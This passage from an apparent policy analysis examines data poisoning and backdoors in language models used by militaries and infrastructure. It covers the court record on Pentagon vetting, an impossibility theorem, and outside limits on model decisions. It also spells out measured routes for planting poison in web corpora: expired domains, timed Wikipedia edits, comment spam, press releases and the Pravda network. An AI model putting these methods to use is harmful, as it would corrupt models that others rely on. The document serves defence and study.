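The researchers offered this as a reason to publish and did not claim that internet-trained models are safe. In the same passage, they warned that poisoning might be more practical than people had believed. Still, the defender benefits in one respect from acting after the attacker, because a developer who keeps the training data can search it years later with methods that did not exist when the attacker wrote the poison.

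In a backdoor attack, though, the attacker plants the poison before training and uses the trigger after the model has entered service, so the defender can inspect the model in between. The attacker can then choose the moment and the target knowing that the inspection is over. The attacker can also try again, because developers collect new data for later models, and anyone can use the public version of a model to check whether an earlier attempt worked. A rule that the military should have new models within 30 days of public release gives the defender less time to inspect them.

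The point about access also supports vetting. If the difficulty of getting into the training set stops most attackers, then vetting, which is meant to make it harder, should stop more of them. Someone who prefers internet-trained models also has to argue that the developers' filtering already makes access difficult enough, and a customer who hasn't seen the filters or the data can't confirm this.

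### What a military customer can inspect

The researchers' "defender" is someone who can examine both the dataset and the trained model. For a commercial model, that person works for the developer. The court record in a lawsuit between Anthropic and the government describes some of what the Pentagon can check itself.

In early 2026 the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop contract terms that barred using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) ruled on 27 August that the designation was unlawful. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reported that the government was expected to fight the ruling.

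Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote in the Pentagon's memorandum justifying the designation that Claude would be a "black box" that "could contain hidden biases or backdoors". He worried that Anthropic itself might disable or alter the model during a military operation. The court found nothing in the government's record to explain how Anthropic could do so. Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it hands over a finished model and cannot then access, change or shut it down. The model stays fixed until a newly trained one replaces it.

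This evidence concerns hidden access for the supplier, not the learned backdoors that poisoning creates. A model that is not updated after delivery is safe from the gradual poisoning that raised the pump alarm's threshold, but it keeps any backdoor it was delivered with.

The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. This doesn't establish how risky such models are, but it does suggest that officials see opacity as normal in the products they buy.

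According to Anthropic's evidence, the department and its cloud providers test every new Claude model before approving it. They give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with those of people and with baseline results. The court noted that the government's record contained no explanation of why this testing would fail to reveal hidden biases. Such prompts would probably miss a learned backdoor, for the same reason an ordinary accuracy test does. Tests designed to find backdoors might do better, depending on how well detection works.

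How much a customer can do depends on what the developer hands over:

| What the customer has | What it can do about poison | What it still can't do |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answers | Test the model with prompts and monitor it in use | Find a backdoor whose trigger never comes up |
| The parameters as well | Search inside the model for signs of a backdoor; train it further on trusted data | Find out where a suspicious behaviour came from |
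| The training data as well | Trace examples to their sources; look for pages known to be poisoned | Recognise poison that looks normal |
| The means to train such a model as well | Remove suspect data and train again | Do so quickly or cheaply |

The tests in the court record require only the model's answers, but most of the defender's advantage depends on access to the training data. Without that access, the military has to rely on the developer to use that advantage on its behalf.

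The White House memorandum addresses this gap partly through contracts. It requires agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can disable or degrade an AI system that the military depends on. Read literally, this covers learned backdoors, since a foreign agency that had planted one could degrade the model whenever it liked. But a contract binds the supplier, not someone who edited a web page years earlier. The contract would help more if it required the developer to keep the training data and search it on request.

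The memorandum also orders the National Security Agency to develop partnerships with AI companies, which may include sharing intelligence about threats and jointly attacking models to find their weaknesses. The only threat named in that passage is distillation, the copying of a model by training another on its answers, but the partnerships could also help against poisoning. If the agency learned that a hostile government controlled certain websites, it could give the addresses to the developer, who could search the training data for them without showing that data to the agency. This would improve the checks, but only for sites that somebody had already identified.

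Infrastructure regulators, and perhaps operators, also want general models. The court's order mentions a request to authorise a Claude model at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors. The commission refused the request the day after the president banned federal use of Anthropic's products. A water company or a hospital would find it harder than the Pentagon to judge such a model, because it has no intelligence agency to help with testing and less power to demand terms from a developer. But it is also unlikely to be able to train its own language model. It can still choose which documents the model can use and keep the model away from the control system.

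## The case for limiting what any trained model may decide

Vetting the training data and checking the finished model both aim to make a backdoor less likely. Another approach is to assume the model could fail and limit the damage if it does. The model can be allowed to advise but not decide, or to act only within limits that something else enforces. People who favour this approach for the most dangerous functions doubt that any choice of training data gives enough assurance. Even Khlaaf and colleagues, who lean towards separating military systems from commercial models, do not think military-exclusive models would solve the problem.

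In the previous section's comparison, limits reduce H, the damage from a successful backdoor attack. H is often easier to estimate than the probability of an attack, because an engineer can work out the most harm a model could do using the controls it has.

Suppose engineers fit the pump from the first section with a mechanical cut-out that stops it at a reading of 62, a figure taken from the manufacturer's design data. The patient attacker who raised the alarm's threshold to 58.7 can still hide a reading of 58, but no training data can change the cut-out's limit. The cut-out needs its own gauge, or an attacker who controls the sensor could feed false readings to both the alarm and the cut-out.

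### The impossibility argument

El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2022), in *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models*, argued that nobody can make a large model both highly accurate and secure against poisoning. They make three assumptions:

- **Much of the data comes from unverified people.** The English Wikipedia has about 4 billion words and all the world's books perhaps 10 trillion, many of them unreliable. A billion people typing 300 words a day produce a hundred times as much as the books in a decade. Half of the training data for one large Google language model was social media conversations.
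- **The model has a huge number of parameters.** It also performs best when it memorises its training data.
- **Honest contributors differ widely.** People asked to name the greatest tennis player of all time give different answers, so a dishonest contributor does not stand out.

Their proof is about how well any method of averaging could resist poisoning. In training, each contributor's data produces a change to the model's parameters, and the computer applies the average of those changes. A poisoner tries to shift that average.

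Suppose 100 contributors each send a number between −1 and 1, and ten of them are dishonest, but nobody knows which. Ninety send −1 and ten send +1. If the ten who sent +1 are the dishonest ones, the honest average is −1. But if those ten are honest people with an unusual view, and the dishonest ones are among the ninety, the honest average is (80 × −1 + 10 × 1) / 90, or about −0.78. The data is identical in both cases, so any method gives the same answer in both. Because the two averages are about 0.22 apart, that answer must be wrong by at least 0.11 in one of the cases.

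In general, with N contributors of whom f are dishonest, and values that can lie up to a distance Δ from zero,

worst-case error ≥ Δ × f / (N − f)

A better algorithm can't solve this problem, because the data doesn't contain the information needed to tell the two cases apart. El-Mhamdi and colleagues add that Δ typically grows with the square root of the number of parameters. For a model with a trillion parameters, Δ would be about a million, so one dishonest contributor in a thousand could cause an error of about 1,000.

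The harm from an error of 1,000 is hard to estimate. Spread evenly over a trillion parameters, it would change each by only 0.001, but an attacker might concentrate it where it matters. The theorem does not show that the error would create a backdoor. It also covers only the worst case for a single average, and El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue, without fully proving it, that training a large model is at least as hard. One of their supporting results, that poisoned data can do as much harm as tampering directly with a model's updates, comes from linear and logistic regression and relies on conditions that deep neural networks do not meet. The proof therefore does not fully support the word "impossible" in the title.

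The bound also falls to zero if f does, so the argument would not apply if vetting removed every dishonest contributor. El-Mhamdi and colleagues call for better ways to certify data providers, but they object that too little certified data exists to train large models and that using only such data would greatly harm performance. They also cite a proof that whoever trains a model can hide a backdoor that testing could not practically expose.

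They propose that regulators should presume large models unsafe to sell until developers prove otherwise, as in the aircraft and pharmaceutical industries. As a further step, if nobody can certify a model, its users can keep it away from decisions where they could not tolerate a failure.

### Why the argument is weaker for narrow models

El-Mhamdi and colleagues say that training can resist poisoning when most contributors are honest and each supplies plenty of data of the same kind. Suppose the 100 contributors are gauges on one pipe, and engineers know that working gauges agree to within 0.01. If ten gauges read +1 and the other ninety agree on a different value, the engineers can discard the ten as faulty or tampered with. The average of the other ninety is then right to within 0.01. El-Mhamdi and colleagues themselves contrast text written by strangers with readings from sensors that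 an organisation owns and audits.

Few real systems fully meet these conditions. The pump alarm had one sensor, so there was no honest majority to compare it with. A plant's pumps age at different rates, and sonar recordings vary with the water. To compare contributors, the developer also needs to know who supplied each example, which requires the provenance records that advocates of vetted data want. In the *BadNets* experiments, the handwritten digits were fairly uniform, but this gave no protection because the attacker controlled all of the training.

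The mathematics, then, does not rule out effective vetting for a narrow model. The case for limiting what the model may decide rests more on ordinary safety engineering, in which a dangerous process does not depend on a single component.

### Official advice for industrial plants

In joint guidance from December 2025, CISA, ASD's ACSC and their partner agencies apply this principle to operational technology, writing that "AI such as LLMs almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" there. Safety here means physical safety, such as preventing a chemical release or a dam failure. The agencies' stated reason is that AI may be unreliable and may hallucinate. They mention data poisoning separately, as a data security issue, so their advice would apply equally to a language model trained on perfectly vetted data.

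The phrase "AI such as LLMs" leaves unclear whether narrow models count. Elsewhere the agencies describe small predictive models that run inside some modern controllers and help keep equipment in a known safe state, which is close to a safety function. The guidance is also voluntary.

The agencies expect language models to work mainly on business networks, perhaps with data exported from the plant, while predictive models work closer to the equipment. They recommend pushing data out of the plant's network without giving the AI system lasting access to that network. This would keep a language model with a backdoor from operating equipment such as valves, though it could still give staff bad advice.

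Some models do influence control directly, and the agencies warn that problems with these can escalate before operators notice. They advise owners to:

- limit active control by AI unless a human is in the loop;
- set safe operating bounds for the equipment;
- provide a way to return to conventional automation or manual control;
- decide in advance how poor the AI's performance must become before the plant stops using it.

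The last measure would do little against a backdoor that nobody has triggered yet. Operating bounds are more useful here, provided software or hardware outside the model enforces them.

Operators who confirm a model's output also need information from outside the model, because otherwise they have nothing to compare its conclusion with. The agencies suggest training staff to check AI output against vibration and temperature sensors, voltage readings and their own senses.

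### The near-boarding of a Chinese ship

An intelligence report has no equivalent of a pressure limit, so protection depends much more on the people who read it. In September 2026 CNN reported that the US military had nearly boarded a Chinese vessel in the Middle East because of a flawed report prepared with AI. According to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), CNN relied on four anonymous sources.

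Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* summarises CNN's account. That spring, during the war with Iran, a special operations analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence reporting on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined open-source material with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, then sent it out.

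Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials took a closer look, according to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*. The officials discovered that AI had helped produce the report and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's request for comment.

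None of these accounts suggests that anyone had poisoned the model or its sources. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* uses the case to illustrate the risk of combining military intelligence with commercial and open-source data. Each added source does give an adversary another place to plant a forged document, but the published facts don't show that combining sources caused this mistake. The chatbot may have misread accurate information. The sources were also combined when the chatbot answered the question, not when it was trained, so a model trained only on vetted data might have made the same error.

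The case also shows that a human in the loop may achieve little. An analyst read the chatbot's answer and sent it on, and officials treated it as regular intelligence because it looked like any other report. The error was found late, when someone checked how the report had been produced. A rule that every report must identify conclusions drawn by AI, and that someone must confirm them from the original intelligence before any use of force, would probably have exposed the error sooner.

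*AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), warns that these systems can lead to misidentified targets or unintended escalation even when a human remains formally in control. In *Fighting with Data*, Pfaff (2026) proposes judging the people, data, models and institutions together instead of the software alone. For the ship, that would mean asking who gave the order and what each reader of the report could check.

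### Objections to tight limits

People are fallible too. An informant can lie, an enemy can bribe an analyst, and El-Mhamdi and colleagues note that disinformation campaigns try to get honest people to repeat their messages. A human's agreement therefore doesn't prove that a model is right, and its value depends on whether the human checked the evidence independently of the model. Suppose a model misidentifies one cargo in 100. If a reviewer examines the original manifest and misses one in ten of those mistakes, one cargo in 1,000 gets through with the wrong label. If the reviewer reads only the model's summary, and nothing in it reveals the mistake, the rate stays close to one in 100.

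A more serious objection is that armed forces adopt AI largely for speed. *Beyond Targeting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes how the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System, which supports targeting decisions. A team of 20 did work that had required 2,000 people in 2003. Part of that gain may come from other changes since 2003, but repeating all the work by hand would plainly eliminate the gain.

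Independent checks need not repeat all the work of the old method. If they took a tenth of the effort, the task would need 220 people, 11 times as many as the Maven team but about a ninth of the 2003 figure. Commanders could also reserve the checks for actions they cannot undo. Some decisions, such as firing at an incoming missile, may leave no time for a person to confirm anything. People then have to set limits beforehand, for example on the area in which a weapon may fire. Conventional automation already handles the fastest reactions in many plants, and according to the joint guidance, AI may be too slow for some control tasks.

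The objection that reviewers may defer to the model is harder to answer, because it applies even when an organisation is willing to have people check the results. Twenty people doing the work of 2,000 have little time to question each result. One of CNN's sources, quoted by Hindustan Times, said there was "no real guidance" on how a human in the loop would prevent civilian casualties or attacks on friendly forces. Reviewers are more likely to catch a mistake if they examine some of the evidence before they see the model's conclusion, but this takes up time that commanders hoped to save.

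Deferring to a model can also leave operators less able to take over when it fails. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that operators who rely heavily on AI may miss safety information that the AI misses, and may lose the skills they need to run equipment by hand. A plant that counts on manual control as a backup has to make its staff practise it while the model is still working.

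## Whether an outsider can get poisoned text into a web-scraped corpus

The case for vetted data is strongest if strangers can easily place text in the corpora that general language models learn from. A stranger has no access to the developer's computers, so the text has to be on a page that a crawler visits and then get through several rounds of automatic cleaning. Since 2023, researchers have measured parts of that path, mostly by simulation. Others have studied what propagandists publish and where it turns up.

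### From web page to training text

Many developers start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, puts each monthly release at roughly 2 billion pieces of content. Turning such a release into training text usually takes six steps, though the order varies:

1. **Crawling.** A program visits pages and saves the raw code that each web server sends.
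2. **Text extraction.** Software discards menus, page furniture and code, and keeps what looks like the main text.
3. **Rule-based filtering.** Simple tests remove pages from blocked addresses and pages that are too short, too repetitive or too full of symbols.
4. **Language filtering.** A small classifier keeps pages in the languages the developer wants.
5. **Quality filtering.** Another classifier scores each page, often by its likeness to Wikipedia or to educational writing, and drops the low scorers.
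6. **Deduplication.** Software removes text that has already appeared elsewhere in the corpus.

Nearly all of these steps test whether a page reads like ordinary prose, not whether it is true or who wrote it.

Developers do inspect some of the data. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Latvian company Tilde filtered the data for a 30-billion-parameter model for 34 European languages. Tilde examined the 300 most frequent web domains in each language and blocked sources that looked unsafe or low-quality. It also blocked domains linked to Russian propaganda, but still found plenty of anti-Ukrainian material on the remaining sites. It then used software to sort the Russian documents into 200 topics and removed about 5% of them by deleting the topics whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT issues.

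That last filter is crude, and it would make the model less useful to a military customer, since an analyst who reads Russian reports needs a model that knows how Russians write about war. It also shows that most of a corpus gets little human review, since a page on the 5,000th most frequent domain gets only the automatic tests.

An outsider could get poisoned text into a web-scraped corpus by publishing a site, taking over a site that a developer already uses, editing a page open to everyone, or adding text to somebody else's page through a comment or an advertisement.

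### Buying expired domains

The founding demonstration concerns image datasets. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) noted that hundreds of earlier papers had assumed an attacker could already change the training data and had examined only the resulting damage. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, they examined whether an attacker could change the data in the first place.

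For reasons of storage, privacy and copyright, the maintainers of many large image datasets publish only a list of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures from those addresses. The pictures can change even though the list stays the same. When the owner of a domain stops paying for it, anyone can buy the name and serve a different picture at the old address. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the later user see different data.

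"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" shows that an attacker could control at least 0.01% of the images in each of ten datasets for about $60 a year by buying expired domains that the datasets link to. In LAION-400M, which lists 408 million images, 0.01% is about 41,000 images. Older datasets had more links to expired domains, with 6.5% of the images in one face dataset from 2010 affected, compared with 0.7% in LAION-400M. Even a new dataset could be exposed. Because COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, an attacker with $1,000 could already have bought the domains behind 0.1% of it on the day it was released.

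An old list of URLs is a risk only if people still download from it. Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each dataset's list, recorded every request, and answered each with "not found". They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They then simulated the attack on their own copy of LAION-400M, replacing 1,000 images (0.00025% of the total) but not their captions, which a domain's buyer can't change. A model trained on this copy misclassified the targeted image in 60% of trials.

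### Timing an edit to Wikipedia

Their second attack targets text from Wikipedia. The site forbids crawling, so developers download snapshots, which it made on the 1st and 20th of each month. The snapshot software worked through the articles in order of their identification numbers at a steady pace, so an attacker could predict when it would reach a given article, in most cases to within about 30 minutes. Volunteers usually revert vandalism within minutes, but an edit made just before the software reaches the article stays in the snapshot for good, even after they remove it from the live page.

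Carlini and colleagues estimated, without editing any articles, that 6.5% of malicious edits to the English Wikipedia would end up in a snapshot. They based this on the error in their predictions of snapshot times and 18 months of records on how fast editors revert changes. They call the figure conservative because it allows only one attempt per article and assumes the worst timing for the attacker. But it ignores Wikipedia's defences, such as limits on how fast one person can edit and bans on offending IP addresses.

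Those defences matter more than the percentage suggests. The Anthropic study needed 250 poisoned documents for a simple backdoor. At a success rate of 6.5%, an attacker would have to make about 3,800 bad edits to land that many poisoned articles, all within the day or so that a snapshot takes, and somebody would probably notice. Changing a handful of articles on one obscure subject looks much more feasible.

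Smaller Wikipedias were often easier targets. Of 35 other language editions, 22 were more exposed than the English one, with estimated exposure ranging from under 1% to 25%. Smaller editions take less time to copy, which makes it easier to predict when a given page will be copied. Models for those languages also tend to depend more on Wikipedia.

### What changed afterwards

The remedy for split-view poisoning is a cryptographic hash, a short code that is computed from a file and changes if anyone alters the file. The maintainer publishes a hash for every picture, and the user's software discards any picture that doesn't match. After Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers, six datasets added hashes, including LAION-400M and the three parts of its larger successor. The researchers also added an option to check hashes to the most popular download tool. But three datasets published after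 the first version of their paper had no hashes.

Hash checks also reject harmless files, because honest websites change their files too. Of the 3.3 million pictures in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the original files exactly. Most of the rest had been resized or re-encoded by their owners, and a strict check would reject all of them. A more tolerant hash would keep them, but an attacker can craft a poisoned picture that passes it.

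For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues proposed copying the articles in random order over 24 hours, which they estimated would protect about 90% of them from a vandal who doesn't know the order. Another option is to hold each snapshot for a day and apply the corrections trusted editors make in the meantime, which would cut the surviving vandalism to a fifth. Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the weakness, but the paper does not record whether they changed the procedure.

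Both remedies depend on a trusted original or a trusted editor. A hash proves that a picture is the one the maintainer saw, which is useful only if that picture was clean. A general crawl of the web has no clean original to compare with, a problem that Carlini and colleagues left open. This is the larger problem for language models. Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a corpus the Allen Institute for AI built for its open models.

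### Comments on other people's pages

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, took up the general crawl in July 2026. Their attacker is someone with a program that posts comments automatically, like the operator of a network of fake social media accounts. This attacker owns no websites and doesn't know which pages a developer will use. The researchers estimated the chance that a comment on a random page reaches the finished corpus:

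P(included) = P(page takes comments) × P(comment survives extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

They got the first number by scanning 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl release for signs of a comment system, which 3.4% had. For the second, they took saved copies of those pages, replaced the real comments with short poisoned questions and answers averaging 37.5 words, and ran standard extraction software. In 71.9% of cases the comment was still there. They then put the pages through the Dolma 3 filters, and 5.5% survived. The product is

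0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 = 0.0013, or about 0.13%

(The paper's introduction gives 0.15%.) At that rate, getting 250 documents into the corpus would take 250 / 0.0013, or roughly 190,000 attempted pages. The stages thin them out as follows:

| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left from 190,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Page has a comment section | 3.4% | 6,460 |
| Comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 4,640 |
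| Page passes rule-based filters | 28.8% | 1,340 |
| Page passes English-language filter | 40.4% | 540 |
| Page passes quality filter | 47.1% | 255 |

Deduplication removed nothing further.

The program finds nowhere to comment on the great majority of the 190,000 pages it attempts. It has to post only about 6,400 comments, which is well within the reach of ordinary comment spam. An attacker can also target pages instead of choosing them at random. Posting only on English pages avoids most of the losses at the fourth stage, and Graf and colleagues warn that developers who publish their data sources and filters make such targeting easier.

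Other factors raise the number of pages an attacker would need to try. In a separate count of pages with comment systems, fewer than a quarter (84,429 of 372,883) let people post without an account, so an attacker who wouldn't register would need to try more than 800,000 pages. Graf and colleagues detected comment systems from the saved page code, which doesn't show whether a moderator or spam filter would have deleted a comment. For good ethical reasons, they posted nothing on real websites and tested posting only on their own copies of standard blogging software. So nobody has measured how many of the 6,400 comments would stay up until the crawler came.

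The 5.5% comes from one openly published set of filters. A large company's private filters might be stricter or looser, and its crawler might visit different pages. Graf and colleagues also compared their 0.13% with Wikipedia's 0.067% share of Dolma 3 and concluded that comments could affect more data than all of Wikipedia. To affect that much, an attacker would have to comment on every page that allows it, or about 68 million comments in a crawl of 2 billion pages.

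Their results suggest that developers can't rely on quality filters to single out poisoned comments. Pages with real comments survived filtering 7.2% of the time, not much more often than pages with poisoned ones. The filters score a whole page, and one short comment barely changes the score of a long article. For the same reason, attackers gain little from rewriting their comments to read better. Graf and colleagues had a language model rewrite comments over several rounds, using feedback from the filters, and survival did not improve significantly.

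Some developers now have a language model paraphrase web pages into cleaner prose before training. When Graf and colleagues did this to pages that had passed the filters, strings of random characters, a poison that teaches a model to produce gibberish, survived in only 1.2% of them. An attacker who wanted 250 such documents would then have to try about 15 million pages. But claims in normal English that one company's products are better than another's survived in 65.3%. Paraphrasing therefore protects quite well against a backdoor that depends on an odd string but poorly against a false statement. Graf and colleagues also trained small models on poisoned comments and found that the comments shifted the models' preferences.

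A developer could close this route more directly, and still use web text, by stripping comments before extraction or by distrusting pages where anyone can post. Stripping comments would remove some useful text, since people answer one another's technical questions there.

### Why advertisements fail and press releases sometimes work

Graf and colleagues found that advertising gives an outsider almost no way to get text into Common Crawl's archive, even though advertisers can place words on thousands of pages without the owners reviewing them. For each advertisement, the web server sends an empty slot and code that runs an auction in the reader's browser and fetches the winning advertisement. Common Crawl's program saves the page without running any code, so the slot stays empty. The researchers found no text advertisements among more than a million advertising slots in the archive.

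Some crawlers do run the code that loads advertisements. Graf and colleagues used one on 10,000 pages, and most of the advertising slots filled. About three quarters of them held a separate page inside a frame, whose contents browsers hide from the surrounding page for security reasons. Another 5.6% contained readable text, but it was Google's topic suggestions or stray code, not the advertiser's words. Advertising networks isolate advertisements for their own purposes, but doing so also keeps the advertisements out of training data.

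The researchers left out sponsored articles, which a site's owner places in the page like any other text. DFRLab's audit suggests that such paid text does get into web-scraped corpora. DFRLab examined Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms that distribute state media under other names. Most of Glassbridge's websites use code to load their articles, so Common Crawl had archived the pages without the article text. The press releases on the same sites were ordinary text, which the crawler could collect. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B could reproduce one of these releases, an advertisement for a Chinese state broadcaster's documentary about the Iraq War, almost word for word.

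### The Pravda network in the archive

The best-known suspected attempt to influence language models is the Pravda network, a set of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the sites only republish content from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, suggested in February 2025 that the network targeted chatbots more than people, and called the practice "LLM grooming".

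DFRLab found 37 articles from Pravda's English-language site in Common Crawl in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. The site publishes a machine-readable list of its own pages, which makes it easy to crawl. But even if all 40,000 pages had been in a single monthly release, they would have made up only one in 50,000 of its pages, and they had built up over many releases.

It is unknown whether any model has learned from the Pravda network's articles. If they survived filtering at the same 5.5% rate as the pages with poisoned comments, about 2,200 would remain, more than the 250 documents in the backdoor experiments. That comparison is rough, partly because the 250 documents shared a trigger and a planted response, while Pravda's articles just repeat claims. A developer can also block each of the network's domains with one line, as Bergmanis and colleagues did, and deduplication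 should remove some of the articles because they are copies. The originals are on other sites and would stay in the corpus.

DFRLab tried to test what a model had absorbed by giving Llama 3.1 405B Base, the version without post-training, the opening sentence of an article to see whether it could continue the text. It couldn't run this test on Pravda articles, because the model's training data ends in December 2023, before most of them existed, so it used older material. The model reproduced nearly verbatim a January 2023 RT article with false claims about American biological laboratories in Ukraine, which Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times. It did not reproduce text from a site belonging to Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, although Common Crawl held almost 10,000 of the site's pages.

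DFRLab reads the second result as evidence that text in the archive isn't guaranteed to end up in the training data. That is true, but the test can't show that Meta had filtered the site out. Models tend to memorise passages that appear many times in their training data, so Doppelgänger's pages may have been included without the model being able to reproduce them.

The same evidence is too weak to support the audit's claim that training data "has already been compromised." RT is a state broadcaster that published the article openly, for human readers. A model that can recite the article has also learned from many others that contradict it. The test shows that propaganda can pass through a large company's filters, but DFRLab did not test whether the finished Llama chatbot repeats the biolab story when a user asks about it.

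### What the chatbot audits measured

Much of the alarm about the Pravda network comes from tests of chatbots' answers rather than of their training data. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers. Many readers took this as proof that the network had poisoned the models.

But a chatbot that searches the web may have found a Pravda page and summarised it. That is not training-data poisoning, and vetting the training data would not prevent it.

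Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, repeated the exercise under more controlled conditions. On 22 April 2025 they put 13 questions based on Pravda's claims to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, asking each question four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim, 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site, and only four did both.

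They criticised NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions, for using obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, and for counting answers that mentioned a false claim only to reject it. They attribute the citations of Pravda to "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published so little that a search returns Pravda instead. Nearly all the citations came in reply to very specific questions that closely matched Pravda's stories, such as claims about laboratories in Armenia.

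The data void explains the Pravda citations well, but it explains less about the other 17 answers, which supported a false claim without citing Pravda. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 supporting answers, while almost all the Pravda citations came from Copilot. Gemini might have found the claims on other sites, gone along with the question's wording, or learned them in training, but the audit doesn't show which. All four chatbots had built-in web search and controlled when it ran, according to an appendix by Alyukov and colleagues. Testing whether the claims came from training would require turning search off.

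Grooming and data voids are also harder to separate than the paper's title implies. Alyukov and colleagues reasoned that successful grooming would show up across all kinds of questions. But a propagandist with limited means might prefer to fill a void, where a few hundred pages face no competition. An article in Lawfare describes a similar case, in which false stories that President Zelenskyy had bought a superyacht called My Legacy and a villa in Tuscany spread across fringe sites until chatbots repeated them, citing Russian propaganda sites. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) also describes data voids as the target of suspected grooming. Alyukov and colleagues accept that someone can create a void artificially. Their audit was small and took place on one day, and they call it preliminary.

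DFRLab notes that bad search results are easier to fix than bad training, because an operator can block a site today and the next answer will leave it out. But in *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), a blocklist of known propaganda sites missed most of the search results that supported a recurring Russian propaganda narrative, because mainstream sites carried the same narratives. Trained reviewers had identified these results by reading 2,183 search results in nine languages. Language models that read the pages did better than the blocklist, but the best scored only 0.73 on a scale where 1 means finding every such page with no false alarms. A developer who filters training data with a list of bad domains probably faces the same difficulty.

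### Languages with little text

Low-resource languages, those with little text online, are probably the easiest for an outsider to poison. The smaller Wikipedias are more vulnerable, and Graf and colleagues point out that a given amount of poison makes up a larger share of the web text in a small language. For Tilde's model, Bergmanis and colleagues had 397 billion tokens of English and under 10 billion of Latvian. To compensate, they repeated the Latvian text more than twice during training, which would also have repeated any poison in it.

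This matters for intelligence work, where a model may be useful for reading languages that few analysts know. Fewer people edit, moderate and fact-check the web in those languages, and a developer in California is unlikely to employ anyone who would notice a planted story. A government that wanted to vet only part of a corpus could reasonably start with the text in those languages, since a few billion tokens are also easier to check than a few hundred billion.

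### Warnings, volunteers and the public record

NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga treats poisoning as already under way. In *The NextGen Information Environment*, Bolt and Lange-Ionatamishvili (February 2026) describe the "deliberate poisoning of Western open-source AI models" as a new front in information warfare. They expect it to grow, with adversaries writing material for machines instead of people. They also suspect that specialised models may be easier to manipulate than general ones. If they are right, a small military model would need more protection than a large commercial one. They urge allied governments to plan for corrupted open-source models and to examine foreign purchases of digital platforms.

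Their report is worth reading as a record of what informed people fear. It summarises four rounds of informal discussion among experts, cites no case of poisoning and carries a notice that it does not represent NATO's opinions or policies. Such warnings call for caution because, according to Alyukov and colleagues, Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their own influence, partly to justify their budgets.

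Some people poison training data openly, as a protest. Nightshade, a free tool that computer scientists at the University of Chicago released in January 2024, lets artists alter their pictures in ways that viewers barely notice. An image generator trained on enough altered pictures of dogs draws cats when users ask for dogs. The artists want to make it expensive for companies to train on work without permission. A campaign called Poison Fountain, which appeared in January 2026, asks website owners to feed computer code with subtle mistakes to AI crawlers.

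Unlike the commenter in Graf and colleagues' study, these volunteers own the pages and need nobody's permission to post. But they advertise what they do, so a developer can collect samples and train a filter on them. They have no evident interest in armies or power stations, but their faulty code could reach a model that later helps to write software for either. They also give a hostile state some cover, because a developer who finds thousands of pages of bad code can't easily tell whether they are a protest or an attack.

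None of these studies documents a confirmed case in which a hostile actor poisoned the pretraining data of a production model and changed its behaviour as intended. Carlini and colleagues searched for one by checking two image datasets for domains that had changed hands and then begun to serve different pictures. The only match belonged to a speculator who was showing advertisements. The closest case in language models is the RT article in Llama, but the evidence there shows only that the model memorised text.

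The lack of a confirmed case is weaker evidence that no poisoning has happened than it would be for most kinds of attack. A backdoor that nobody has triggered causes no incident to investigate, and the large companies do not publish the corpora an outside investigator would have to search.

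## How much poison it takes and whether it survives later training

An outsider who gets text into a training corpus needs enough of it to change the model, and the change has to survive post-training. Until recently, researchers usually measured the amount as a poison rate, the share of the corpus that is poisoned. Large models look safe by this measure because developers train them on more text. At a rate of 0.1%, an attacker needs 100 million poisoned tokens in a corpus of 100 billion, and 11 billion in a corpus of 11 trillion. If success depends instead on the absolute amount of poison, a larger corpus gives no such protection, and it may even help the attacker because it includes more pages that strangers can write on.

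### The experiment behind the figure of 250 documents

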